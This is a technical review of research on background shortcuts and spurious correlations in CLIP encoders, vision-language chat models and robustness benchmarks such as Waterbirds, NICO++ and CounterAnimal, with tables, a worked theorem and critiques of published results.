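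Warnings were less successful in the SpurLens study. The next table shows the recognition gap on HardImageNet, in percentage points, and the share of Spurious ImageNet photographs in which the model wrongly reported that the object was present. Each cell lists the results for Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA 1.6, in that order.

| Prompt | Recognition gap | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 6.2, 10.4, 6.2 | 9.5%, 11.0%, 12.5% |
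| Majority vote over three wordings | 6.1, 9.8, 6.0 | 8.6%, 7.5%, 11.0% |
| Describe all objects and beware of misleading backgrounds | 8.2, 8.6, 8.0 | 16.4%, 15.1%, 24.6% |
| Describe the picture first, then answer | 12.9, 10.8, 17.3 | 4.0%, 7.6%, 5.6% |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 8.1, 9.6, 6.9 | 4.8%, 10.3%, 9.5% |

The general warning made all three models report more objects that weren't there. The warning also included an instruction not to ignore real objects, which may have made the models more likely to answer "yes". When the models described the picture first, they reported fewer nonexistent objects but missed more real ones, especially when the cue was absent. A prompt that named the cue left the recognition gap about as large as before, even though it used information from the search that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

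These results don't contradict the finding for Qwen3-VL. The three models are older, and they had to decide whether an object was present, while Qwen3-VL had to choose between two kinds of bird in pictures that always contained one.

### Encoder or language model

To test whether the encoder alone could produce the recognition gap, Hosseini and colleagues averaged the patch embeddings from Qwen2-VL's encoder and trained a linear classifier on them for each HardImageNet class. The classifiers had an average gap of about 6 to 8 points, similar to the full model's. The researchers conclude that the encoder is at least partly responsible.

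The similar averages are weak evidence that the encoder is the main cause. The classifiers may have learned the link between object and cue from the ImageNet photographs they were trained on. If the encoder were the main cause, classes with large gaps in the classifiers should also have large gaps in the chat model, but the correlation between the two sets of gaps was only 0.25, or 0.48 when computed from ranks. With 15 classes, even 0.48 could be due to chance.

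Two other experiments removed the object from the picture. The first used a completely black image. Qwen2-VL still reported COCO objects 5.5% of the time and Llama 4.0%, while LLaVA never did. Nothing in the image could suggest an object, but the false reports may only show a tendency to answer "yes". In a similar test, taking the majority answer to the three questions eliminated such false reports.

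In the second experiment, the researchers deleted the patches that covered the object before the encoder processed the picture. Qwen2-VL reported the missing COCO object in 35.3% of pictures with the cue and 15.1% without it. The cue clearly matters, but the encoder still processes the surroundings, so either the encoder or the language model could be responsible. The remaining patches also keep their positions, so the outline of the hole may reveal the object.

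A cleaner test would connect the same encoder to several language models, and the same language model to several encoders, with the same training for each combination. None of these studies did that, so they can't show how much a better encoder would help.

### MM-SpuBench: questions written around CLIP's errors

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) is a set of 2,400 multiple-choice questions about photographs, drawings and other images from five public datasets. Its designers first classified the images with CLIP ViT-L/14. They kept images whose correct class was outside CLIP's top answers but not far down the list, which for most of the datasets meant a rank between 4 and 40. The upper limit was meant to exclude mislabeled images and images that show too little of the object.

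GPT-4V then received each image with the correct label and CLIP's incorrect labels. It listed the object's core features and the spurious attributes that might explain CLIP's mistake. It also assigned the image to one or two of nine types, such as background, co-occurring objects, colour and relative size. Finally, it wrote a question with one correct option and three misleading ones. The question could refer to the object only by its position or surroundings. The designers removed questions that did not agree with human knowledge.

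One picture shows a person holding a black boot over a bathroom sink, next to a bottle of mouthwash. The question is what item is beside the hygiene products, and the options are a container for liquids, a small piece of furniture, a personal hygiene accessory and a footwear object. The correct answer is the footwear object, but the designers report that a model chose the container. Both the picture and the wording of the question suggest something that belongs in a bathroom, so it can expose a shortcut in the encoder or in the language model.

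A wrong answer on *MM-SpuBench* can't show which spurious cue caused the error, or even that a shortcut did. A model that misidentifies a boot in an unusual setting, for example, may have failed to recognise the boot itself. Checking this would require a similar question about the same boot in a shoe shop. *MM-SpuBench* has no such matched pairs, so its scores combine shortcut use with general difficulty.

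The table shows accuracy for six commercial models of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52.1% | 54.8% |

GPT-4V ranked first, but it had also generated the questions, which may have favoured it. Its accuracy was 83.6% on questions about backgrounds and 67.6% on those about relative size, so backgrounds were not the hardest part of the test.

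Among the open models, LLaVA 1.6 scored 32.6% with a language model of 7 billion parameters, 50.1% with one of 13 billion and 74.7% with one of 34 billion. All three versions use a CLIP encoder, so the language model evidently has a large effect on the score. A larger language model may rely less on the setting, or it may be better at understanding the question.

#### Step-by-step reasoning

Three of the six commercial models did better when prompted to reason step by step, and three did worse. But the prompt also told the models which type of spurious correlation the image contained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

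The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Qwen3-VL-Thinking reasons before it answers, but Roder and Schweighofer did not compare it with a version that answers directly. Settling the question would require asking the same model the same questions with reasoning on and off, without mentioning the background.

### The first results on CounterAnimal

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested two early chat models, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA 1.5, on CounterAnimal's natural photographs. To save computing time, they gave the models 20 possible answers for each animal instead of 1,000, choosing the names that a CLIP model was most likely to confuse. They asked each model to name the main object and calculated how well each of the 20 names fitted as its answer. They also tried a separate yes-or-no question for each name, but accuracy fell sharply because the models often said "yes" to animals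 that were not there.

MiniGPT4's accuracy fell 8.26 points, from 47.99% on the easy photographs to 39.73% on the hard ones. LLaVA 1.5's fell 9.97 points, from 40.06% to 30.09%. These drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but the chat models' low accuracy may have kept the drops small.

The comparison with CLIP also seems to contain a mistake. The table of these results includes five CLIP models, supposedly tested with the same 20 answers, but their figures match those from the test with 1,000 answers to two decimal places. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, has 85.38% and 70.28% in both. Removing 980 wrong answers can't make CLIP less accurate and should correct at least some of its errors, so the figures were probably copied from the wrong test. Until someone tests the CLIP models with 20 answers, the table can't show whether the chat models' drops were smaller than CLIP's.

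## Why contrastively trained encoders keep the background

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why CLIP uses the background even without training on a benchmark's images. The first is that training on captions rewards the encoder for recognising scenery. The second is that the embedding stores both the object and the background. The third is that zero-shot classification has no step that could correct how much weight each gets.

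### Captions reward any cue that helps

A caption can tie a word to a background in two ways. If the caption mentions the background, as in "a duck on a pond", the encoder has to recognise ponds to match the picture with its caption. If the caption is only "a duck", the pond still helps, because a picture with a pond is more likely to belong to a caption about ducks than to one about tractors. Ye and colleagues describe this second case. If most pictures captioned "a photo of a landbird" show land, CLIP may learn to place that caption near pictures of land instead of near the features of the bird.

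In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly contrastive training favours an easy cue. They added a meaningless identifier to each training image and to its captions, so that a model could match them by the identifier alone. A small model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned CLIP both learned mainly the identifiers and neglected other information that image and caption shared. Two methods meant to prevent this helped only partly. A background such as a pond is a much weaker clue than these identifiers, so the experiment is better evidence that contrastive training can favour an easy cue than of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

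### A theorem with one object and one background

Wang and colleagues proved in 2024 that contrastive training can produce a background shortcut. Their model reduces each picture to two numbers, one for the core feature (they call it the invariant feature) and one for the background. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be +1 for water and −1 for land. In training, a equals y with probability p. The two numbers follow normal distributions:

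$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y,\ \sigma_c^2),\qquad z_s\sim\mathcal N(\mu a,\ \sigma_s^2)$$

The core feature z_c varies around y because some waterbirds look more typical than others. μ is the strength of the background relative to the bird. The picture and its caption come from the same two numbers. Each encoder is linear, meaning it only multiplies its input by a matrix. The loss is a simplified contrastive loss that raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of false ones.

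The theorem has four conditions:

- The background varies less than the bird (σ_s < σ_c).
- The link between bird and background is almost perfect, with p close to 1.
- The background is strong, with μ at least (σ_c² + 2)/2.
- The number of training pairs is large, and the number of dimensions of the images and texts grows at least in proportion to it.

The zero-shot error on pictures whose background disagrees with the bird is then very likely to be at least 1 − Φ(κ₁). Where the background agrees, the accuracy is at least 1 − Φ(κ₂). Both bounds leave out a term that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and

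$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_c^2+2-2\mu p}{D},\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_c^2}{D},\qquad D=\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}$$

If σ_c² = 1, μ = 2, σ_s = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the background is strong enough, since 2 is more than 1.5. Then D = √(4 + 1.96) = 2.44, so κ₁ = (3 − 3.8)/2.44 = −0.33 and κ₂ = −4.8/2.44 = −1.97. The model misclassifies at least about 63% of ducks in forests and correctly classifies at least about 97% of ducks on water.

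The reason is easier to see in the score that decides the answer. After training, each feature's weight depends on how strongly it varies together with the core feature in the captions. The prompt for a class describes its average member over all backgrounds, so the prompt's own background value is zero. The model answers "waterbird" when

$$(1+\sigma_c^2)\,z_c+\mu(2p-1)\,z_s>0$$

In the example, the weights are 2 for the bird (z_c) and 1.8 for the background (z_s). For a duck in a forest, z_c averages 1 and z_s averages −2, so the score averages 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 and the usual answer is "landbird".

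The published proof seems to contain two mistakes here. It gives the background a weight of 2μp − 1, or 2.8, and uses −1 instead of −2 as the average value of the forest. The mistakes partly cancel. Correcting both gives an error of about 77% where the background disagrees and an accuracy of over 99% where it agrees, so the published bounds still hold in this example.

The theorem describes the limit of ever larger datasets, so it guarantees nothing for a dataset of a given size. CLIP's encoders are also far from linear, and no one has measured μ for real photographs. Most importantly, the theorem has no counterpart for ordinary training, so it suggests why CLIP might learn backgrounds but not why it would learn them more than other models do.

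### Fine-tuning CLIP on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning CLIP. One was contrastive, with captions that named either the object or both the object and the background colour. The other was the ordinary way, with a new classifier on the image encoder. For the comparison they built ColoredCOCO, which puts nine kinds of object from COCO on plain coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the pictures in each class had that class's own background colour, and the rest had one of ten other colours. In the test with new colours, each class appeared on eight colours other than its own, probably those of the other classes.

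| Encoder | Training | Usual colours | New colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object named | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object and colour named | 97.1% | 1.7% |
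| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 1.3% |

All but one of the fine-tuned models scored below the 11% expected from guessing, so the colour was misleading them. They could still recognise the objects, since a model that reaches 94% on the usual mixture must correctly classify at least 70% of the pictures that lack their class's own colour. The colour overrode the object mainly when it was associated with another class.

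The paper concludes that contrastive fine-tuning was no more robust than ordinary training, even when the captions named the background. When the captions named the object, contrastive fine-tuning did worse than ordinary training on ResNet-50 but much better on ViT-B/16, so the results do not show that it is less robust in general. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP lost less than two points on the new colours. It learned this shortcut from ColoredCOCO, so the experiment is not evidence that it had already learned one in pretraining.

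To check whether CLIP's text encoder had misunderstood the captions, the researchers ran another test on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, replacing each caption with an exact code for digit and colour. Contrastive and ordinary training again gave similar results. In one version with ten digits and reversed colours, accuracy was 48.0% with contrastive training and 52.1% with ordinary training, with standard deviations above five points. But with exact codes as captions, the contrastive task amounts to two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour. The test therefore shows that a model can learn to name the colour and still use it to predict the digit, but it is weak evidence about contrastive training itself.

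### Object and background as a sum

Contrastive training may also affect how an encoder stores a scene. BAP, the repair that retrains an encoder on pasted birds, relies on CLIP's embedding of a picture being roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas measured how nearly this holds by pasting COCO objects onto Places backgrounds to make 300,000 composites. If v_a is the embedding of the object alone, v_b that of the background alone and v_ab that of the composite, their score is the cosine similarity

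$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the composite's embedding points in the same direction as the sum. The table gives the average for ViT-B/16 encoders. MAE is a self-supervised encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Encoder | Training | S |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 0.91 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 0.82 |
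| Supervised | ImageNet-21k labels | 0.75 |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 0.73 |
| Supervised | ImageNet labels | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 0.66 |

Convolutional networks showed a similar pattern, with 0.79 for CLIP and 0.66 for a network trained on ImageNet labels. Zaazou and Thomas suggest that the background remains strongly encoded and that this "may account for" errors caused by backgrounds.

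The score shows at most that the background is present in the embedding. If the forest part of the duck's embedding is equally similar to both class prompts, it doesn't affect the answer. A separate background part is also easier to remove. The scores don't track shortcut use well either. SigLIP 2 has a much higher S than CLIP, but it did about as well on Waterbirds zero-shot and better with a linear probe.

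Comparing S between encoders also requires a baseline, because some encoders place all pictures in a narrow range of directions. Suppose any two pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.5. A composite unrelated to both the object and the background would score 0.58, and an encoder that ignored the background completely, so that v_ab equalled v_a, would score 0.87, which is higher than CLIP's score. CLIP's ability to name scenes is therefore better evidence that its embedding contains the background. Recomputing S with the wrong object or background would show how much of the difference between encoders comes from the narrow range.

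Hiding parts of an image is a better test of whether a model uses the background. With this method, Agarwal and colleagues traced a small minority of CLIP's ImageNet errors to the background, such as a grassy field that led CLIP to answer "croquet ball".

### Zero-shot classification cannot reweight the cues

If an image embedding is the sum of an object part and a background part, its similarity to a prompt is also a sum, with one term for each part. Suppose the duck adds 0.15 to the similarity with "waterbird" and 0.14 to the similarity with "landbird", while the forest adds 0.08 to the first and 0.11 to the second. The totals are 0.23 and 0.25, so CLIP classifies the image as "landbird". A linear probe could learn weights that make the forest count equally for both classes, but in zero-shot classification the prompts fix the weights, so errors on ducks in forests don't lead to any correction.

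But reweighting the cues can also increase reliance on spurious ones. On Waterbirds, a linear probe on CLIP had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP when a few training images broke the link between bird and background, but far lower accuracy when none did. Dreyer and colleagues also found that objects that often appear together affected zero-shot CLIP less than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings, though their choice of test images favoured that result.

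Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that zero-shot use is crucial to CLIP's robustness, because training a new classifier brings back the weaknesses of ordinary training. Zero-shot use skips that step, which explains why CLIP can't unlearn a background cue while it is used this way, but not how it learned the cue in the first place.

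### CLIP's robustness on ImageNet variants

Each of these explanations is hard to reconcile with CLIP's good results on other tests. Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by the same procedure, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause of this smaller drop in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

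They used "effective robustness", which corrects for the fact that more accurate models usually do better on every test. They fitted a curve β that predicts an ImageNet model's accuracy on the variant from its accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of another model f is the amount by which it exceeds the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{variant}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

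If models trained on ImageNet that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the variant, a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the variant has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 contrastively on the photographs and these texts, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the contrastive training from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

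They then tried to get CLIP's robustness without training on image-caption pairs. They trained an encoder on about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same image and uses no text. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The resulting model had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on its variants. A CLIP model trained on the full collection had 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

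Contrastive methods without text had little effective robustness when trained on ImageNet alone. Varying CLIP's prompt templates and class names across more than a hundred combinations changed its accuracy, but gave no more robustness than mixing in random guesses would. Fang and colleagues conclude that varied training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that captions matter mostly because they make varied images easy to collect.

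This conclusion also suggests an explanation for the background shortcuts. If the images determine what a model learns, CLIP will learn the pairings of animal and scenery that are common on the web, and an ImageNet model will learn those common in ImageNet. That fits the reversal on CounterAnimal when the photographs were selected using an ImageNet model. But the ImageNet variants test this explanation only indirectly, because only ObjectNet deliberately varies the background, and it also changes the objects' rotation and viewpoint.

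### When captions could help

Xue and colleagues replied in 2023 that varied images are only part of the explanation. Their theory uses the data model that Wang and colleagues later adapted, but with a weaker background (μ = 1). Suppose most cows stand on grass. Grass looks much the same in every picture, while cows differ in shape and colour. Ordinary training makes a model rely more on the steadier cue, the grass, and the model then gets at most a third of the cows on unusual backgrounds right, according to a 2020 theorem by Sagawa and colleagues. Contrastive training also requires the model to match each cow with its own caption rather than another cow's, so learning what individual cows look like helps. The contrastive model's accuracy on unusual backgrounds is 69% when σ_c = 1.

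The two theorems appear to contradict each other mainly because they assume different background strengths. The next table shows the corrected score for the earlier example when only μ changes.

| Strength of background (μ) | Accuracy, background agrees | Accuracy, background disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 23% |

Contrastive training can thus produce a fairly robust model or one that does worse than guessing, and the theory doesn't show which kind CLIP is.

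Accuracy on unusual backgrounds also depends on the captions. In this model, it falls from 69% to 50% if the captions never describe how one cow differs from another. Describing how the grass varies makes no difference. This may be why naming the colour didn't help on ColoredCOCO, where the captions contained nothing about the object except its class.

Xue and colleagues describe another way captions could help. Most pictures of trees show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf may have a bare tree behind it. If the caption mentions the bare tree, a contrastively trained model can learn that trees needn't be green, whereas a classifier trained only on the label "wolf" gets no training signal about trees. In one worked case, ordinary training reaches at most 60% accuracy and contrastive training reaches 100%. By the paper's formula, though, that case requires more than about 3,500 classes,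 and twice as many if captions mention only half of such details. Web data might meet this condition, but a small dataset would not.

Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two collections of captioned images. On six ImageNet variants, contrastive training gave higher effective robustness (accuracy beyond what accuracy on the original test predicts) than ordinary training, and the advantage shrank when class labels replaced the captions. The contrastive models were less accurate on the original test, so the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on the variants.

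These results and those of Fang and colleagues can both be true. Detailed captions may well help, even though typical web captions add little beyond a label. Much Flickr text barely describes the object's appearance. For example, one photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night".

### Later comparisons on the same images

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also held the training images constant, comparing CLIP with supervised classifiers on mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. CLIP was slightly but consistently more robust, perhaps because of its richer captions. When a whole style was missing from training, the classifiers sometimes matched CLIP.

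In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same 10 million web images, with the same network and number of passes over the data. With linear probes, accuracy fell from 65.8% on ImageNet to 53.0% on ImageNetV2 for CLIP, and from 66.4% to 53.5% for DINO. From CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to its newer version, CLIP lost 7.9 points and DINO lost 6.1. CLIP's embeddings grouped pictures more by type of object and printed text, and DINO's more by colour and style. These results give no reason to expect CLIP to depend more on scenery than DINO does, but the tests don't measure this directly.

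*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) directly compares frozen encoders on background benchmarks by training classifiers on them with only one image per class. On Spawrious, the test with dog breeds in different landscapes, classifiers trained on one random real image per class reached 46.2% with CLIP, 68.1% with DINOv2 and 31.8% with MoCo v3, another encoder trained without captions. Other ways of choosing the image gave DINOv2 an even larger lead over CLIP. MoCo v3's low score shows that training without captions is not enough to do well on this test, and DINOv2's lead may come from recognising breeds better.

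On Waterbirds, CLIP scored higher than DINOv2 with all three kinds of real training images. With random ones, for example, CLIP scored 71.9% and DINOv2 57.1%. With artificial training images, DINOv2 scored higher, 82.1% to CLIP's 77.9%. But a classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8%, exactly what MoCo v3 scored with the artificial images, so some of these classifiers may hardly have distinguished the birds.

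### Whether CLIP is especially prone to shortcuts

The evidence doesn't support the general claim that contrastive training with captions makes an encoder more dependent on backgrounds than training with labels does. The main evidence for the claim is CounterAnimal, where accuracy dropped less from easy to hard photographs for ImageNet models than for CLIP models. But the photographs were selected using a CLIP model, and most of the ImageNet models' advantage disappeared among models that were equally accurate on the easy photographs. When Alavi fine-tuned a CLIP model and a supervised one with the same recipe on watermarked Waterbirds images, their worst-group accuracies were almost the same. Comparisons of models trained on identical images found either no difference in robustness or a small advantage for CLIP, but the tests were not designed to isolate backgrounds.

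CLIP has other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to printed words and compression artifacts, but they are no reason to expect it to rely more on the background.

For DINOv2 and other encoders trained without text, the question is still open. The matched encoders of Liu and colleagues are well suited to answering it because they were trained on the same images with different methods. Researchers could test both on natural photographs, chosen without looking at any model's errors, of the same animals against common and rare backgrounds. A third encoder, trained on the same images with labels taken from their captions, would separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

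## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 training methods on eight established benchmarks and found that the rankings often disagree. This matters because developers who want to repair a model often pick a method that did well on a published benchmark, which makes sense only if methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

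They built on a library of methods and results from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, who had trained over 10,000 models. The eight benchmarks include Waterbirds, CelebA and ImageNet-9. Two others consist of text and one of chest X-rays. The remaining two use natural photographs:

- MetaShift asks the model to tell cats from dogs, and its cats are more often indoors and its dogs more often outdoors.
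- NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light.

### The best method on Waterbirds did badly on NICO++

Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and it was negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy on NICO++. Last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, but the second worst on NICO++, at 23.7%.

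In a table in the same paper, the best method on Waterbirds is instead LISA, which trains on blends of images and scores 87.0%. Bell and colleagues compared the rankings using scores that Yang and colleagues had already published, but ran their own new experiments for the table. The published scores are also slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test images.

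The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ scores is weak. Across the 19 methods in the published tables, including ordinary training, the correlation is about −0.15, and without DFR it is +0.18. With so few methods, neither figure is clearly different from zero. A good score on Waterbirds is therefore a poor guide to performance on NICO++, but there is little evidence that methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

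The NICO++ scores are also very imprecise, because the benchmark has up to 360 groups and the worst one can be tiny. In the new runs, group DRO scored 33.33%, sampling equally from every group scored 35.56%, and the focal loss, which emphasises difficult examples, came first with 37.78%. Each score is an average of three runs, and these averages are exactly what would result if none, one or two of the runs, respectively, scored 40% and the others 33.33%. In a group of 15 photographs, those two scores differ by one correct answer. The focal loss ranked very differently in the published scores for the same benchmark, where it tied for fifteenth of 19.

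DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ was also about nine points below that of ordinary training, so noise alone does not explain its poor result there. DFR trains its final classifier on validation images, and NICO++ has about 145 of these per class, compared with about 1,000 training images. The validation images may be too few for the classifier to learn to tell 60 classes apart.

Waterbirds and NICO++ also pose different problems. Label and attribute are strongly associated in Waterbirds (Cramér's V of 0.87) but only weakly in NICO++ (0.20), and some NICO++ groups have no training images. Yang and colleagues therefore list NICO++ as a test of rare and missing groups, not of spurious correlations. In their experiments, the repairs consistently helped with spurious correlations and unequal class sizes but not with missing groups.

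A small change to Waterbirds can greatly change how methods rank. When Roder and Schweighofer trained eight methods on the standard set, DFR came second, with 90.7% accuracy on the worst group. After they removed the 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the type of bird, DFR came last with 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

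Bell and colleagues propose three requirements:

- Ordinary training must fail on some group. To check this, they calculate the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained model's accuracy across groups. It is 23.6 points for CelebA, 12.7 for Waterbirds and 0.7 for ImageNet-9.
- The benchmark must separate the methods. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods is 13.9 points for CelebA, 5.3 for Waterbirds and 2.2 for ImageNet-9.
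- The benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

MetaShift shows why the second requirement matters. Methods' scores on it have a standard deviation of only 3.0 points. Published scores such as 81.5%, 83.1% and 84.6% match 53, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 65, so its worst group seems to contain 65 photographs. If so, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and many of the differences between methods could be chance.

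*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that many popular robustness tests lack the harmful changes they are supposed to contain. On these tests, ordinary training does best, and models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data. If the new data broke a shortcut that the models relied on, ordinary training should do worse.

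ImageNet-9 meets none of the three requirements, partly because of how the library uses it. The library has no background labels for ImageNet-9, so the methods treat its nine classes as the groups. The classes are the same size, so reweighting has nothing to correct, and Yang and colleagues report identical scores for ordinary and reweighted training. The original background-swapping test by Xiao and colleagues did find large differences in accuracy.

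### K: how much reweighting helps the worst group

To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues train two copies of the same network. One gets ordinary training. The other gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels in the worst test group:

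$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

X stands for the images in that group, Y for their correct labels and M for the network. Suppose the ordinary network gives a duck on a forest path a 20% probability of being a waterbird, and the reweighted network gives it 75%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3.75, and its natural logarithm is 1.32, the value of K for Waterbirds. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that K is an average over images, which the size of K suggests.

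| Benchmark | K | Reweighting multiplies the probability of the correct label by |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 3.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.6 |

K depends on how strongly the label and attribute are associated and on how easily the network can learn each of them. CelebA has the highest K even though its Cramér's V is only 0.31. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K because the backgrounds became less useful, while adding noise to the birds raised it. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by group DRO gave almost the same values of K, with a correlation of 0.97.

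K measures how much reweighting helps, so it can be low even when a model relies on the background. For example, reweighting cannot help a group that has no training images. The negative value for NICO++ means that reweighting made predictions for the worst group worse. K also rises when the ordinary network is very confident in its mistakes, even if it makes no more of them.

The researchers use K to test the third requirement by measuring how fast each benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows. For Waterbirds, the correlation between rankings of methods falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K, compared with 0.15 for MetaShift and 0.03 for ImageNet-9. The comparison includes Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that the researchers made with urban and rural backgrounds. Citybirds has the same K as Waterbirds, so close agreement between the two probably raised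 this rate of decline for both.

### Choosing the benchmark with the closest K

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the benchmark with the closest K and use the method that performed best on it. They tested this advice on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The task was to recognise 42 kinds of object, and the groups were geographic regions.

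The benchmark closest to Dollar Street was NICO++, where the focal loss had come first. On Dollar Street, the focal loss reached 59.3% in the worst region, compared with 58.7% for group DRO, the best method on average over all the benchmarks. The gain is only 0.6 points, and the focal loss may have come first on NICO++ because of a single photograph. Dollar Street also has a low K, so the researchers question whether methods for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce its regional differences.

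They repeated the test with seven benchmarks, treating each in turn as the developer's own data. Together with Dollar Street, that makes eight tests.

| Way of choosing a method | Average worst-group accuracy over the eight tests |
|---|---|
| Best on average over all benchmarks (group DRO) | 71.5% |
| Best on average over valid benchmarks (resampling) | 72.3% |
| Best on the benchmark with the closest K | 71.8% |

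Using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result in five of the eight tests, including one tie, but on MetaShift it led to a method that scored 7.7 points lower than resampling. Averaging over the benchmarks that meet the requirements is simpler and, on these figures, works at least as well. That average may have had an unfair advantage, however, because it seems to include scores on the dataset being tested.

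K also requires group labels, so it can't help with a shortcut that nobody has identified. All the image results come from ResNet-50 networks trained on each task. K doesn't apply to zero-shot classification because it compares two ways of training. Agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is right. For example, Waterbirds and Citybirds use the same birds and the same procedure, so wrong species labels would affect both.

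### Rankings of CLIP and other encoders

No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison of methods with CLIP or DINOv2, but Yang and colleagues tried several encoders with three of the methods in 2023. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B networks after ordinary training.

| Pretraining | Waterbirds | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 40.4% | 33.3% |
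| DINO, ImageNet | 63.9% | 30.0% |
| Labels, ImageNet | 51.2% | 20.0% |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 48.0% |
| Hashtags, 3.6 billion Instagram photographs | 82.7% | 50.0% |

DINO is more than 23 points ahead of CLIP on Waterbirds but slightly behind on NICO++. The benchmarks give the same result for networks trained on labels or hashtags, which improve with more pretraining data. CLIP's low scores on Waterbirds probably depend on the training recipe, since Zaazou and Thomas reached 72.6% when they fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16. The table is therefore weak evidence that CLIP is worse than DINO.

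Zero-shot rankings agree only a little better. In the rankings by Sarridis and colleagues, six models are in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, compared with about two expected if the rankings were unrelated.

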